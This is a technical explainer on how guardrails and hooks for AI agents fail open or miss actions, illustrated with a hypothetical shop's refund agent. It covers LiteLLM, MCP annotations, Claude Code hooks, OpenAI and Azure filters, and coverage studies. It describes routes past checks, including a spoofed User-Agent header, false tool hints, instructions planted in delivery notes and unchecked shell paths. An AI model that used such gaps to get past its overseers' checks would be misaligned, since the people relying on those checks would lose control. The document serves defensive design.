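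Suppose the request scan flags 50 of the shop's 5,000 daily messages. The gateway then scans the replies to the other 4,950 and skips the replies to the flagged 50. If 10 of the skipped replies and 5 of the others leaked customer data, the log would contain at most 5 of the 15 leaks. A team that judged its agent by this log would conclude that the agent almost never leaks data, because the log omits most of the conversations where somebody was trying to cause a leak. A safeguard outage has a similar effect, since a failed request scan also cancels the scan of the reply.

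To get both verdicts, the integrator has to set `logging_only_continue_on_input_failure` to true. Despite its name, this setting covers requests that the scan flagged as well as technical failures. LiteLLM leaves it off so that existing installations behave as before. It has no effect if the integrator uses `logging_only_scope` to limit the scan to only requests or only replies.

These rules apply only to safeguards that use LiteLLM's general scanning interface. Some integrations have their own logging code, including Presidio, a tool that finds personal data. Presidio ignores the "input" and "output" values of `logging_only_scope` and uses its own setting, `presidio_filter_scope`. LiteLLM rejects those values for Presidio if somebody enters them while the gateway is running. If they are in a configuration file, the gateway starts anyway, ignores them and writes an error to the log. "Logging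 only" can also mean masking personal data in the logs, as in one of LiteLLM's examples, where the model still receives the card number.

A safeguard with `logging_only` in its configuration may still block requests, because one safeguard can have several modes. With both `pre_call` and `logging_only`, it blocks bad requests and also scans in the background. The mode can also vary by request. In one LiteLLM example, a safeguard blocks by default but only logs when the "User-Agent" header identifies a particular coding tool. The sender writes that header, so anyone who can directly call a gateway configured this way could put the tool's name in it and turn off blocking for their own requests.

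### Two meanings of "advisory"

The word "advisory" does not specify whether the recipient of a finding may ignore it, and two established uses of advice differ on this.

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server, often run by another company, offers the tools, and the agent's program, called the client, calls them. The server can annotate each tool with four yes-or-no hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool changes nothing, and the others cover whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If the server leaves the hints out, the client is supposed to assume that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively.

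The supplier writes these annotations about its own tool, and the protocol does not check that they are true. The November 2025 revision of the protocol's specification tells clients to consider them untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A newer revision appeared in July 2026, so an integrator should check the wording in the one its client uses. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the documentation of an official software library, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

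A false hint can switch off a safeguard. Clients commonly use `readOnlyHint` to decide whether to ask the user before a call. Suppose the shop connects its agent to an outside loyalty scheme whose "check points" tool carries the hint but spends the customer's points. A client that trusts the hint will call the tool without asking first.

During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol reports that most clients consider a server trustworthy if a user installed it. Where an integrator needs a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing,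 which confines a program to a closed environment. Annotations are still useful for tools that the shop runs itself, or as one input among several to a stricter rule.

In aviation, an "advisory" can be mandatory. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision is likely, it issues a "resolution advisory" to each crew, telling one to climb and the other to descend. TCAS can't move the controls, so it works only if both crews comply.

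On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's official report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute. The jets were at the same altitude when, 43 seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded them to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

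The rules did not make clear which instruction took priority. According to the BFU, one international document required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but that requirement was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Another described the system as an aid to pilots and left them free to use their best judgement. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow its advisories. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions as most important for avoiding collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory.

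In the BFU's view, the system's design required pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once. It criticised German regulations for using the word "recommendation", because this gave pilots a choice the design did not allow. Three months after the accident, it recommended that international rules require pilots to follow these advisories even against a controller's instruction.

The BFU identified other causes besides unclear wording. The controller was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict too late. The air navigation company had tolerated such night shifts for years. The Tupolev's crew had also never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. We can't know whether clearer rules alone would have saved them.

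A software team can write the priority into the program instead of relying on people to remember it, but it can also do this by accident. Suppose the refund agent's fraud check returns "hold" as an advisory result, and a supervisor has already approved the refund. If the program looks for an approval first and pays as soon as it finds one, the approval always takes priority, because the program never reads the fraud check's result. The supervisor, like the controller, may not know there was a warning. The shop should decide which takes priority, and show the supervisor the fraud check's result before asking for approval.

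## Find out what happens when the check fails

A fraud check that returns "hold" has at least returned something. A check that crashes or times out leaves the program to decide about the refund with no verdict at all. It can fail open and pay, or fail closed and refuse. (People used to electronics may get these terms backwards, because an open circuit carries no current.)

Many programs handle only two outcomes, "allowed" and "flagged". If the check itself fails, the program records whichever of the two the programmer treated as the default, often "allowed".

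### Blocking and failing are separate settings

A team that sets a safeguard to "block" may assume that nothing gets past it unchecked. But "block" normally describes only what happens to flagged items. In LiteLLM's integration of Gray Swan's safeguard, `on_flagged_action` controls what happens to a flagged request, and `fail_open` controls what happens when the safeguard itself fails. The table shows how they combine for two of the flagged actions, "block" and "monitor". (A third, "passthrough", replaces the model's reply with a message about the violation.)

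| | `fail_open: true` (the default) | `fail_open: false` |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged action "block" | Stops flagged requests, but lets everything through during an outage | Stops flagged requests, and stops everything during an outage |
| Flagged action "monitor" | Stops nothing | Lets flagged requests through, but stops everything during an outage |

If the shop uses "block" and keeps the default, the safeguard works on most days but gives no protection when the check has an outage. With "monitor" and `fail_open: false`, the same outage can take the whole shop offline, even though the safeguard never stops an attack.

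LiteLLM treats the check as failed if Gray Swan's service doesn't reply, or if the reply has no score, a score outside the expected range of 0 to 1, or a score sent as text. A reply marked as an error is also a failed check, even if it includes a valid score. Under the default, a request that scored 0.95 would therefore go through if the reply was also marked as an error. LiteLLM logs these cases as `guardrail_failed_to_respond`, so the shop can at least count them.

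With `fail_open: false`, the gateway returns an error instead. If it has already started streaming the model's reply, it can only end the stream with an error, and the user keeps whatever text has arrived.

Other gateways offer the same choice under different names. WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* describes an option called "Passthrough on Error", which lets both requests and replies skip Amazon's guardrail when it is unavailable. WSO2's examples set this option to false, so the check fails closed for integrators who copy them, whereas LiteLLM's recommended settings for Gray Swan make the check fail open.

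### Claude Code: exit code 2 blocks, exit code 1 doesn't

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Developers can attach their own checks to it. Anthropic uses "hook" for both the attached code and the point where it runs. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can stop it, so many teams use one to enforce a policy. Suppose the shop's developers want a hook that stops any command that touches the live order database.

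The hook is usually a small script. Every program returns a number, called its exit code, when it ends. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number, usually 1, means failure. In Claude Code, however, exit code 2 blocks the tool call, while 1 and all other failure codes normally count as a "non-blocking error", according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference* (November 2026 version).

A script can also print a decision as JSON, a structured text format. The table gives the default result for a `PreToolUse` hook.

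| The script prints | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 | Any other exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid JSON decision | The decision applies | Blocked | The decision applies |
| Faulty JSON | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Plain text or nothing | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |

"Not blocked" means the hook has no effect and the call continues through Claude Code's normal permission process, which may still ask the developer for approval. If the developer has turned off those approval requests, the hook may have been the only check left.

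Anthropic already described other exit codes as non-blocking in July 2025, but people still get this wrong, including people who write guides. The Prompt Shelf lists exit code 1 as blocking the tool call, and says a missing program or a network timeout will block it too. A developer who relied on that guide would wrongly think the hook failed closed.

### Four hooks that let the command through

Each of the following hooks has an author who expects a block and, by default, doesn't get one.

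Suppose a typo in the settings names `check-comand.sh` when the file is `check-command.sh`. The shell can't find the script and exits with code 127, so the agent's command goes ahead. Claude Code shows a notice that includes "No such file or directory", which helps only if someone reads it. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127*, a troubleshooting guide, cites a bug report in which a space in an unquoted path stopped eleven `PreToolUse` hooks from starting. They missed 6,865 invocations in a single session, and the tool calls proceeded. According to Aident, such a hook can appear in Claude Code's list of hooks and work when a developer runs it by hand.

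If the checking script crashes, whether the command still runs depends on the script's language and the kind of error. A Python script that crashes on a command it can't parse exits with code 1, and the command runs. A syntax error in a Bash script produces exit code 2, which blocks the command. Python also exits with code 2 if it can't find the script it was told to run, so a typo in the script's path may or may not block the command, depending on how the settings start the script.

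If the script asks a policy server for a decision and the server hangs, Claude Code waits up to the hook's time limit, which is 600 seconds by default for this kind of hook. It then cancels the hook and discards its output, so the check has no effect. Anthropic warns users not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

*A 403.* A hook can also send the tool call to a web service. The shop's service recognises the live database and answers with HTTP status 403, "Forbidden", as many web services would. Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as an error in the hook, and the command goes ahead. This case is the most frustrating of the four because the service reached the right verdict. To block the call, it has to report success and put the refusal in the body of its answer:

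```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "No access to the live order database"
  }
}
```

### The onFailure setting

Claude Code version 2.1.295 introduced a setting that makes a hook fail closed. A developer adds it to the hook's entry in the settings file. In this example, `timeout` also cuts the wait from ten minutes to ten seconds:

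```json
"timeout": 10,
"onFailure": "block"
```

With `onFailure` set to "block", all four hooks above stop the command. Claude Code counts a hook as failed if it can't start, exits with a code other than 0 or 2, times out or returns faulty JSON. A hook that calls a web service also counts as failed if the connection fails or the service returns a status outside the 200s. To test the setting, Anthropic suggests leaving the script missing and asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`. If the setting works, Claude Code blocks the command and gives the reason.

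The setting can break hooks that used to work. Suppose a script exits with code 1 as a warning but prints a valid decision to allow the command. By default, the printed decision applies and the command runs. With "block" set, Claude Code treats the exit code as a failure and stops the command. To allow the command, the script has to exit with 0 instead.

There are also faults that Claude Code can't recognise as failures:

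- A script catches its own error, prints nothing and exits with 0. This looks the same as having no objection.
- A script prints the word "deny" as plain text and exits with 0. Plain text is not a decision, and it isn't a failure either.
- A shell script runs the policy check and then does something else, such as uploading statistics. The script's exit code is that of its last line, so a check that exited with 2 can turn into a script that exits with 0. Anthropic's example avoids this by adding `|| exit $?` after the check, which ends the script at once with the check's own code.

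`onFailure` has no effect on hooks that run in the background, because Claude Code has already continued without waiting for them. It also has no effect on four events that mark the end of a piece of work, such as `Stop`, which runs when Claude finishes responding. Anthropic exempts these events because Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. Blocking a stop sends the agent back to work, so a `Stop` hook that failed closed could keep it working indefinitely.

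Anthropic documents the setting only for hooks that run a command or call a web service. A hook can also call a tool on a Model Context Protocol server. If that tool returns an error or the server isn't connected, the action goes ahead.

Even where Claude Code accepts the `onFailure` setting, a hook failure normally has only the same effect as exit code 2 at that event. The exception is `PermissionRequest`, where exit code 2 has no effect, but a failure denies the request if `onFailure` is set to "block". Anthropic suggests using the `MessageDisplay` hook to hide API keys in Claude's replies before they appear on screen. If that hook fails, Claude Code shows the original text, including the keys. Exit code 2 has the same result, so `onFailure` can't prevent this.

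### When the default is reversed

Some Claude Code setups fail closed without being configured to. A team that tests only one of these could wrongly conclude that other setups do the same.

The Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents on top of Claude Code. Its hooks can be callbacks, which are functions inside the integrator's own program. By default, if a `PreToolUse` callback takes too long, Claude Code blocks the tool call. If the callback crashes, the call continues through the normal permission process and the program receives a warning. A developer who tests the callback only with a long delay could therefore wrongly conclude that it also blocks the call when it crashes.

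Anthropic says that a callback timeout blocks the user's prompt because the callback may be "acting as a policy gate that must not fail open". The same reason could apply to a callback that crashes, or to a script in a settings file. Backward compatibility may explain why those cases are handled differently, since many existing hooks only write logs or format files, and their owners would not want a crash to stop work.

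Callbacks have their own `onFailure` setting. If the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support it, the SDK reports an error at startup and sends no prompt. The setting has no effect on errors the callback catches itself. Anthropic recommends catching errors inside callbacks that send notifications, but letting them propagate from callbacks that act as guards. A guard copied from the notification example will fail open even with "block" set.

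The other reversal depends on which shell the computer has. On Windows, Claude Code normally runs hook commands through Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that comes with Git for Windows. Without Git Bash, it uses Windows PowerShell, and a `PreToolUse` command that goes through the shell then blocks the tool call if it fails or times out. If somebody later installs Git for Windows, the same hook can start to fail open with no change to its settings. Two developers could share a settings file and get opposite behaviour, so it's safer to set `onFailure` explicitly on every hook that enforces a policy.

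### What OpenAI's library calls "fail-safe"

OpenAI's guardrails library adds checks to ordinary calls to a model. When a check flags something, the library blocks by default, according to its *Tripwires* documentation. The library's *Quickstart*, as worded in November 2025, describes two modes for checks that can't run. In "Fail-Safe Mode", the default, the program continues and receives `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value that a clean message produces. In "Fail-Secure Mode", which the integrator turns on with `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the library raises an error.

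An engineer who works on trains or machinery would probably expect the first name to mean the opposite. In safety engineering, a fail-safe device leaves things in a harmless state when it fails. A train's air brake, for example, uses air pressure to hold the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the train stops. A guardrail built this way would stop the refund if the guardrail failed.

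OpenAI's pair of names matches the one used for electric door locks, and may come from it. A fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can escape a fire, while a fail-secure lock stays shut. For a door, "safe" refers to the people inside. A guardrail doesn't trap anyone, so opening it keeps the service running but leaves the people the check was meant to protect without that protection. Integrators should therefore look up what the program receives when a check can't run, rather than rely on the word "safe".

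OpenAI's example of a check that can't run is one with an invalid model name. Unlike a timeout, this fault affects every request until somebody fixes it. It could also appear long after launch, such as when the provider retires the model that the check uses. The number of flagged messages would then fall to zero, which a team could easily mistake for good news. To avoid this, the team needs to count failed checks separately from clean ones, which it can't do if both return only `False`.

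### Azure OpenAI completes the request unfiltered

If Microsoft's filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a page from 2024, describes this behaviour, and Microsoft still documented it in April 2026.

The response has HTTP status 200, the normal code for success, and contains the model's text. The only sign of trouble is an error object inside `content_filter_results`, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that looks for `filtered: true` won't find it and will treat the reply as clean. It can't treat missing results as a warning either, because Microsoft says that a reply that passes the filter may come without any moderation details. It has to look for the error itself:

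```python
results = (choice.get("content_filter_results")
           or choice.get("content_filter_result")   # older spelling
           or {})

if "error" in results:
    hold_for_recheck(choice)   # the filter did not run
else:
    continue_with(choice)
```

The code tries two names because the 2024 page spells the field without the final "s", so a program written from that page may look for the wrong field name.

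Microsoft lists this check among its best practices but describes no setting that would make the service refuse the request instead. An integrator who wants the system to fail closed has to build that into the program. This works well for the refund agent, since the program can refuse to run a tool call from an unfiltered reply. If the reply is streamed, the program may act too late, after the user has already seen some of the text.

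### A thousand unchecked requests

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a day, and the check times out on 1% of them. If the check fails open, 1,000 requests a day go through unchecked.

If one request in a thousand is dishonest, the 1,000 requests will include about one dishonest one, which will cost the retailer £40. Failing closed would prevent that loss but would also turn away about 999 honest customers, so on these figures failing open is clearly the better choice.

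Timeouts tend to cluster, though, because a check slows down when it is busy and stops during an outage. The calculation assumes they occur at random. The table compares three possible distributions of the same 1,000 failures over a day.

| When the failures happen | Chance that one dishonest request goes unchecked | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the day | 1% | 10% |
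| 910 in a busy hour with 10,000 requests, 90 in the rest of the day | 9.1% in the busy hour | 61% in the busy hour |
| All in one outage of about 14 minutes | 100% during the outage | 100% during the outage |

A monitoring report would show a 1% failure rate in every row. A dishonest customer who discovers the outage could request as many refunds as they can type in 14 minutes, and could tell others. If all 1,000 unchecked requests were dishonest, the loss would be £40,000. Dishonest customers can also create a busy hour themselves by sending a flood of requests or very long messages that take longer to check.

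Some failures are worse still because they depend on the content of the request, which the attacker chooses. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes a hook that was supposed to deny `git push`, the command that uploads code. The script pasted the agent's command into its JSON response, which came out malformed, so Cursor ignored the response and ran the command. The user fixed this by building the response with a tool that produces valid JSON whatever the command contains. With the original script, a misplaced quotation mark could be enough to get a command past the check. A respondent on the forum agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

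Clustering also makes backups less useful. If a second check fails on 1% of requests independently of the first, both fail on only 0.01%, or 10 requests a day. If both use the same service, they fail together on 1,000 requests a day. A retry has the same weakness, and it adds load to a service that is already failing. A backup should therefore share as little as possible with the main check. Claude Code applies the most restrictive decision from all the hooks that match a tool call, so a simple local script can still deny a command after a hook that depends on a remote server has failed.

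The problem is bigger for agents that take many steps. If an agent makes 20 tool calls per task and the check fails on 1% of calls at random, about 18% of tasks will include at least one unchecked call.

### Choosing between open and closed

The main argument for failing open is availability. If the check fails closed, the shop's refund agent can't be available more often than the check is. A check that works 99% of the time will put the agent out of action for about seven hours in a 30-day month, even if the shop's own systems never fail. When another company runs the check, that company's outages also stop the shop's refund agent.

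A faulty check can also stop all work, including its own repair. yurukusa's *7 Common Hook Mistakes*, a community guide to Claude Code, lists the Bash syntax error first. The broken script exits with code 2, and if the hook applies to every tool, the agent can't even read files to find the fault. dak-dev warns of the same problem when a security check has a missing dependency, and advises developers to apply each hook to as few tools as possible. A developer who has lost a morning to a broken hook may well remove it and not put it back.

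The argument for failing closed is strongest when the action is irreversible and somebody has a reason to attack. Failing closed also makes people notice the failure. Customers will complain within the hour if the refund agent stops paying refunds, but if its check stops working and the refunds continue, nothing draws attention to the fault, and it can last for thousands of calls, as in the session that Aident describes.

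A safeguard that the shop runs only to count false alarms should fail open, since it protects nothing and shouldn't be able to break anything. The shop should review that setting when the safeguard starts to block. If a team changes "monitor" to "block" but leaves `fail_open` on, the safeguard will block what it flags but still let everything through when the check fails.

With a blocking safeguard, the shop can decide separately for each type of action what the agent does when the check fails. The agent can keep looking up signed-in customers' own orders during an outage, because an unchecked lookup does little harm. For refunds, the program can put requests in a queue, tell customers that the refund will take longer than usual, and run the checks when the service is back. No refund is paid without a check, and honest customers still get their money, though later. A queue suits an outage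 better than sending every case to staff, who would need 50 hours to review 1,000 requests at three minutes each.

A queue won't work for actions that have to happen immediately. For those, the shop could fall back on a cruder check, such as a fixed rule that allows one refund of up to £20 per customer while the main check is down. The rule would refuse the refund for the £40 kettle and let some small frauds through, but it would cap the loss. It should run on the shop's own machines without any outside service, because the outage that stops the main check could otherwise stop the fallback too.

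## Find out what the check can see

The £20 fallback rule caps the shop's losses only if every refund goes through it. Likewise, no safeguard can stop an action that never reaches it, even in blocking mode. Gaps in coverage are hard to notice because a check that is never called leaves no record, not even the error that a crashed check usually leaves in a log.

### First agent, last agent, attached tools

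Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. A triage agent reads each message and hands anything about money to a refund agent, which has the refund tool. The shop uses the OpenAI Agents SDK and attaches its input guardrail to the refund agent, the riskier of the two. The guardrail doesn't run when a conversation arrives by handoff because, according to OpenAI's documentation, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, which here is the triage agent. Output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, so one attached to the triage agent doesn't run when the refund agent writes the reply.

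The shop can move the input guardrail to the triage agent, but the guardrail will still inspect only the customer's first message. The refund agent also reads tool results, such as a delivery note in the order record, and somebody may have planted an instruction there.

Tool guardrails suit refunds better. The integrator attaches them to the tool, and they run on every call to it, whichever agent makes the call. But they cover only function tools, which the integrator defines in its own code. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guide, lists these exceptions:

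- hosted tools, which run on a provider's servers
- the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files
- handoffs, which the SDK presents to the model as tools but runs through separate code
- calls to another agent through `agent.asTool()`, which has no direct option for a tool guardrail

A shop that wraps its refund agent with `asTool()` can still put the guardrail on the refund tool itself.

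Arcjet, a company that sells checks for this SDK, describes teams that add an input guardrail and then ask why `refund_order` still ran. The guardrail checked the customer's text, but nothing checked whether the refund was allowed. Arcjet has a commercial interest here, though it admits that its own product can't deny hosted tools, handoffs or shell commands on this SDK either. It also reports that integrators can now attach OpenAI's tool guardrails to tools from a local Model Context Protocol server, but not to tools from a hosted server. The SDK has a separate approval setting for those.

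### Messages and routes that LiteLLM skips

LiteLLM's gateway handles every message between the shop's program and the model, but an integrator can set it to pass some of them to the model without inspection. `skip_system_message_in_guardrail` exempts the system message, which contains the shop's instructions to the model, and `skip_tool_message_in_guardrail` exempts the results of tool calls.

LiteLLM gives a good reason for skipping system messages. Some desktop programs send a long system prompt with every request, and a strict attack filter can block the request even when the user's own text is harmless. Skipping tool results is riskier. A customer can write "refund this order in full" in a delivery note, and the order lookup will pass it to the model as a tool result that the safeguard never inspects.

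Many integrations ignore the skip settings, including those for Aporia, Model Armor and Azure Content Safety, and the settings have no effect on some routes, such as OpenAI's Responses API. The safeguard may then receive text that the integrator meant to keep from it. If the shop skipped tool results to keep customers' addresses from an outside company, that company could still receive them.

Another setting, `stream_scope`, can limit a safeguard to streamed or unstreamed requests. By default, the safeguard covers both. An integrator might choose `non_streaming` because the output check comes too late on streamed replies. But a single value applies to all of the safeguard's modes, so the input check would also stop running on streamed requests. Any program could then avoid both checks by requesting a stream. LiteLLM lets integrators avoid this by setting the scope separately for each mode.

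A safeguard can also miss whole programs. Unless `default_on` is true, LiteLLM runs it only where somebody has asked for it, for example in the request or in the settings of an API key. If the shop builds a second app that uses the same gateway and forgets to name the safeguard, that app's requests go unchecked. To see which safeguards ran, a developer can add `include_guardrail_response: true` to an unstreamed request. The reply then lists them, and an empty list means none ran.

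A safeguard may run without reading the field that matters. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* documents a safeguard that looks for attacks and personal data. The page is unusually exact about what the safeguard reads, listing the input fields that LiteLLM verified in version 1.110.3 and what the output check reads.

| Route | Input text verified | Reply text that the output check reads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | User messages | The reply's text, if unstreamed |
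| OpenAI Responses | The `input` field | None |
| Anthropic Messages | User messages, but not the top-level system prompt | None |

The Responses route also has an `instructions` field, which the integration sends to Lakera. In LiteLLM's test, a request with flagged text only in that field still reached the model provider, so LiteLLM describes blocking based on that field as unverified. The verified coverage also excludes messages between agents and calls to Model Context Protocol tools.

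For the refund agent, the output check is the bigger concern. In Chat Completions, a tool call is in a separate field from the reply's text, so a check that reads only the text misses the refund call. Gray Swan's safeguard does inspect tool calls in the same `post_call` mode, so the shop can't tell from the mode's name whether a check can stop a refund. If the shop's developers move from Chat Completions to Responses, Lakera's output check will no longer inspect the replies, even if its configuration hasn't changed.

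### Names that match no tool

A hook in Claude Code has a matcher, a pattern that selects the tools the hook applies to. Suppose the shop's developers connect Claude Code to a server called `payments` and want a hook to check every call to it. The matcher `mcp__payments` would match nothing, even though the server's refund tool appears in Claude Code as `mcp__payments__refund`.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compares a matcher with a tool's whole name if the matcher contains only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, spaces, commas and vertical bars. Any other character makes the matcher a regular expression, a pattern that can match part of a name. The developers need `mcp__payments__.*`, where the full stop and asterisk stand for any further text.

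| Matcher | What the developers want | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__payments` | Every tool on the payments server | No tools |
| `mcp__payments__.*`, when the server comes with a plugin | Every tool on the payments server | No tools, because the names start with `mcp__plugin_` and the plugin's name |
| `mcp__.*__refund.*` | Every tool that pays customers | Nothing for a tool called `issue_credit` |
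| `Bash` | Every shell command | Nothing for commands run with the PowerShell tool |
| `Edit.*` | The Edit tool | The Edit tool and the NotebookEdit tool |

The `onFailure` setting doesn't help with a matcher that misses its tool, because Claude Code never tries to start the hook and so has no failure to report. Cloud sessions don't read the personal settings file on a developer's own computer, so a hook saved there may be missing from those sessions. LiteLLM versions since 1.111.0 catch one mistake of this type by rejecting unknown safeguard names when somebody saves them to an API key or a team.

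Developers can narrow a hook further with an `if` condition, such as `Bash(rm *)` for commands that delete files. Claude Code looks inside combined commands, and it runs the hook anyway if it can't determine which commands the input contains. Anthropic still describes the filter as best-effort and recommends Claude Code's permission system for a firm ban. A hook on shell commands receives only the text of the command, a limit that no matcher can fix. If an agent ran `python tidy.py` and the script issued refunds, the command text wouldn't show it.

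### How much gets past: the guardscope study

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured which of an agent's actions a safeguard checks. They began by listing 15 ways that the harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls, can produce an effect. These include calls to tool servers, direct network connections, background processes that outlive the original call, and jobs that the agent submits to a scheduler.

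The researchers then described eight designs, from no safeguard to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles file and network operations. They worked out on paper which paths each design would check. The table shows four of the eight.

| Where the safeguard sits | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | The full content of the call |
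| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network traffic blocked | 3 | The full content of the call |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13, if it has the right hooks | File paths and network addresses, but no tool names or message content |

Every design outside the kernel misses five paths, including background processes and scheduled jobs. Putting a gateway in front of a harness that has its own checks gives the safeguards more data to inspect but doesn't cover any more paths.

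To test the analysis, the researchers had a program replay the same 15 actions under each design so that the runs were comparable. No model took part. They ran every design on a harness called Pi and repeated one of them on another, OpenClaw. The actions used only four of the 15 paths. The safeguards included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a gateway called agentgateway, Pi's own checks, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel.

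A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the safeguard's. They counted an action as "checked" if the safeguard evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, and "prevented" if something outside the safeguard's policy stopped it, such as a network block. Before each run, the safeguard had to refuse one forbidden action, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake a safeguard that was still starting up for one with a gap in its coverage.

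Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and Pi's own checks with a gateway in front evaluated all seven. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or opened network connections directly, and they took effect unchecked in every run. A gateway that covered only HTTP tool servers recorded decisions only on calls to those servers. Blocking direct network traffic as well stopped both direct network actions.

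ActPlane had nearly the opposite gaps. It evaluated seven of the eight direct actions, allowing six and killing one process, but it missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. A kernel safeguard could in principle check tool calls too, but ActPlane's hooks didn't cover them. On these figures, ActPlane and Pi's checks would together have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the study reports no run that combined them.

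The researchers chose the actions, so these counts don't estimate how much a working agent does unchecked. They reasoned out the results for the other 11 paths without measuring them. They drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that the safeguard evaluated the action, so a safeguard with a badly written policy could check a fraudulent refund and allow it. ActPlane loaded on only one of the kernel versions the researchers tried.

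In the shop, a gateway can distinguish a £40 refund from a £4,000 one, but it misses a script that contacts the payment provider directly. A kernel safeguard can detect the script's connection but can't read the refund amount.

### What a check could guarantee with full coverage

Some rules cannot be enforced at the moment of action, even by a check that receives everything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which ones. It models a gate that inspects each proposed action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Actions are irreversible once they take effect. The gate must stop every violation and never interfere with an agent that is following the rule.

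Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if two conditions hold. First, every violation must happen at a definite point, when a particular action breaks the rule whatever comes later. Second, the gate must be able to recognise that action from its memory and the facts it receives.

A running example in the paper is a payments assistant with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. A gate can enforce the cap by keeping a daily total for each recipient. If the cap is £100 and a recipient has already received £80 that day, the gate blocks another transfer of £40.

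No such gate can enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." The confirmation might still come however long the wait, so there is no point at which the rule has definitely been broken. The gate can't take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would interfere with any agent that was going to send the confirmation. The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as paying no refund until the confirmation is in the outgoing mail queue.

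The proof assumes that the gate decides on every action and that its facts are correct, including the date. A coverage gap can therefore cause wrong decisions about actions that the gate does receive. If a staff member refunds £80 by hand and the refund isn't recorded in the gate, the gate's total for that customer stays at zero, and it will let the agent pay out another £100.

Many safeguards also depend on a model's judgement, for example about whether a text contains personal data. Ray shows that the information available to such a judge limits its accuracy. For any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false alarms. Combining several judges that use the same information can't lower that minimum, but giving them more information sometimes can.

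One of Ray's experiments shows how much it can matter whether a check sees where an instruction came from. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice with identical wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output. A judge that received only the action could do no better than chance. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half, while a model with 3 billion parameters reached only 56.1%. A refund check that receives the tool call without the conversation likewise can't tell a customer's request from an instruction in a planted note.

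Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In 949 simulated episodes, one gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a smaller paired comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate can't always show how it would behave with one, which limits what an observe-only trial can predict.

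Ray's last result is about rules that never fire, a more general form of the matcher problem in Claude Code. If a policy language is expressive enough, no program can always determine whether a rule could ever block anything. A program can determine this for simpler languages that cover spending caps and withdrawn permissions.

### A coverage table for the refund agent

A coverage table is more likely to be complete if the shop starts by listing every action that could send money, or something worth money, to a customer, rather than starting from its list of safeguards. It then works out whether the check receives each action. The table below assumes that the shop has put a tool guardrail on `issue_refund` in OpenAI's SDK, and it includes some features that the shop might add later.

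| How money can move | Does the guardrail on `issue_refund` receive it? | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent calls `issue_refund` | Yes | Check the order's owner and the amount |
| Another agent calls `issue_refund` | Yes, if it has the same guarded tool | Give every agent that version of the tool |
| An agent issues store credit through another function tool | No | Attach a guardrail to that tool too |
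| An agent calls a refund tool on the payment provider's hosted server | No | Require approval, or remove the tool |
| An agent runs a shell command that contacts the payment provider | No | Keep the provider's key away from the agent and block the connection |
| A scheduled job retries failed refunds overnight | No, only the original call | Check again when the job pays |
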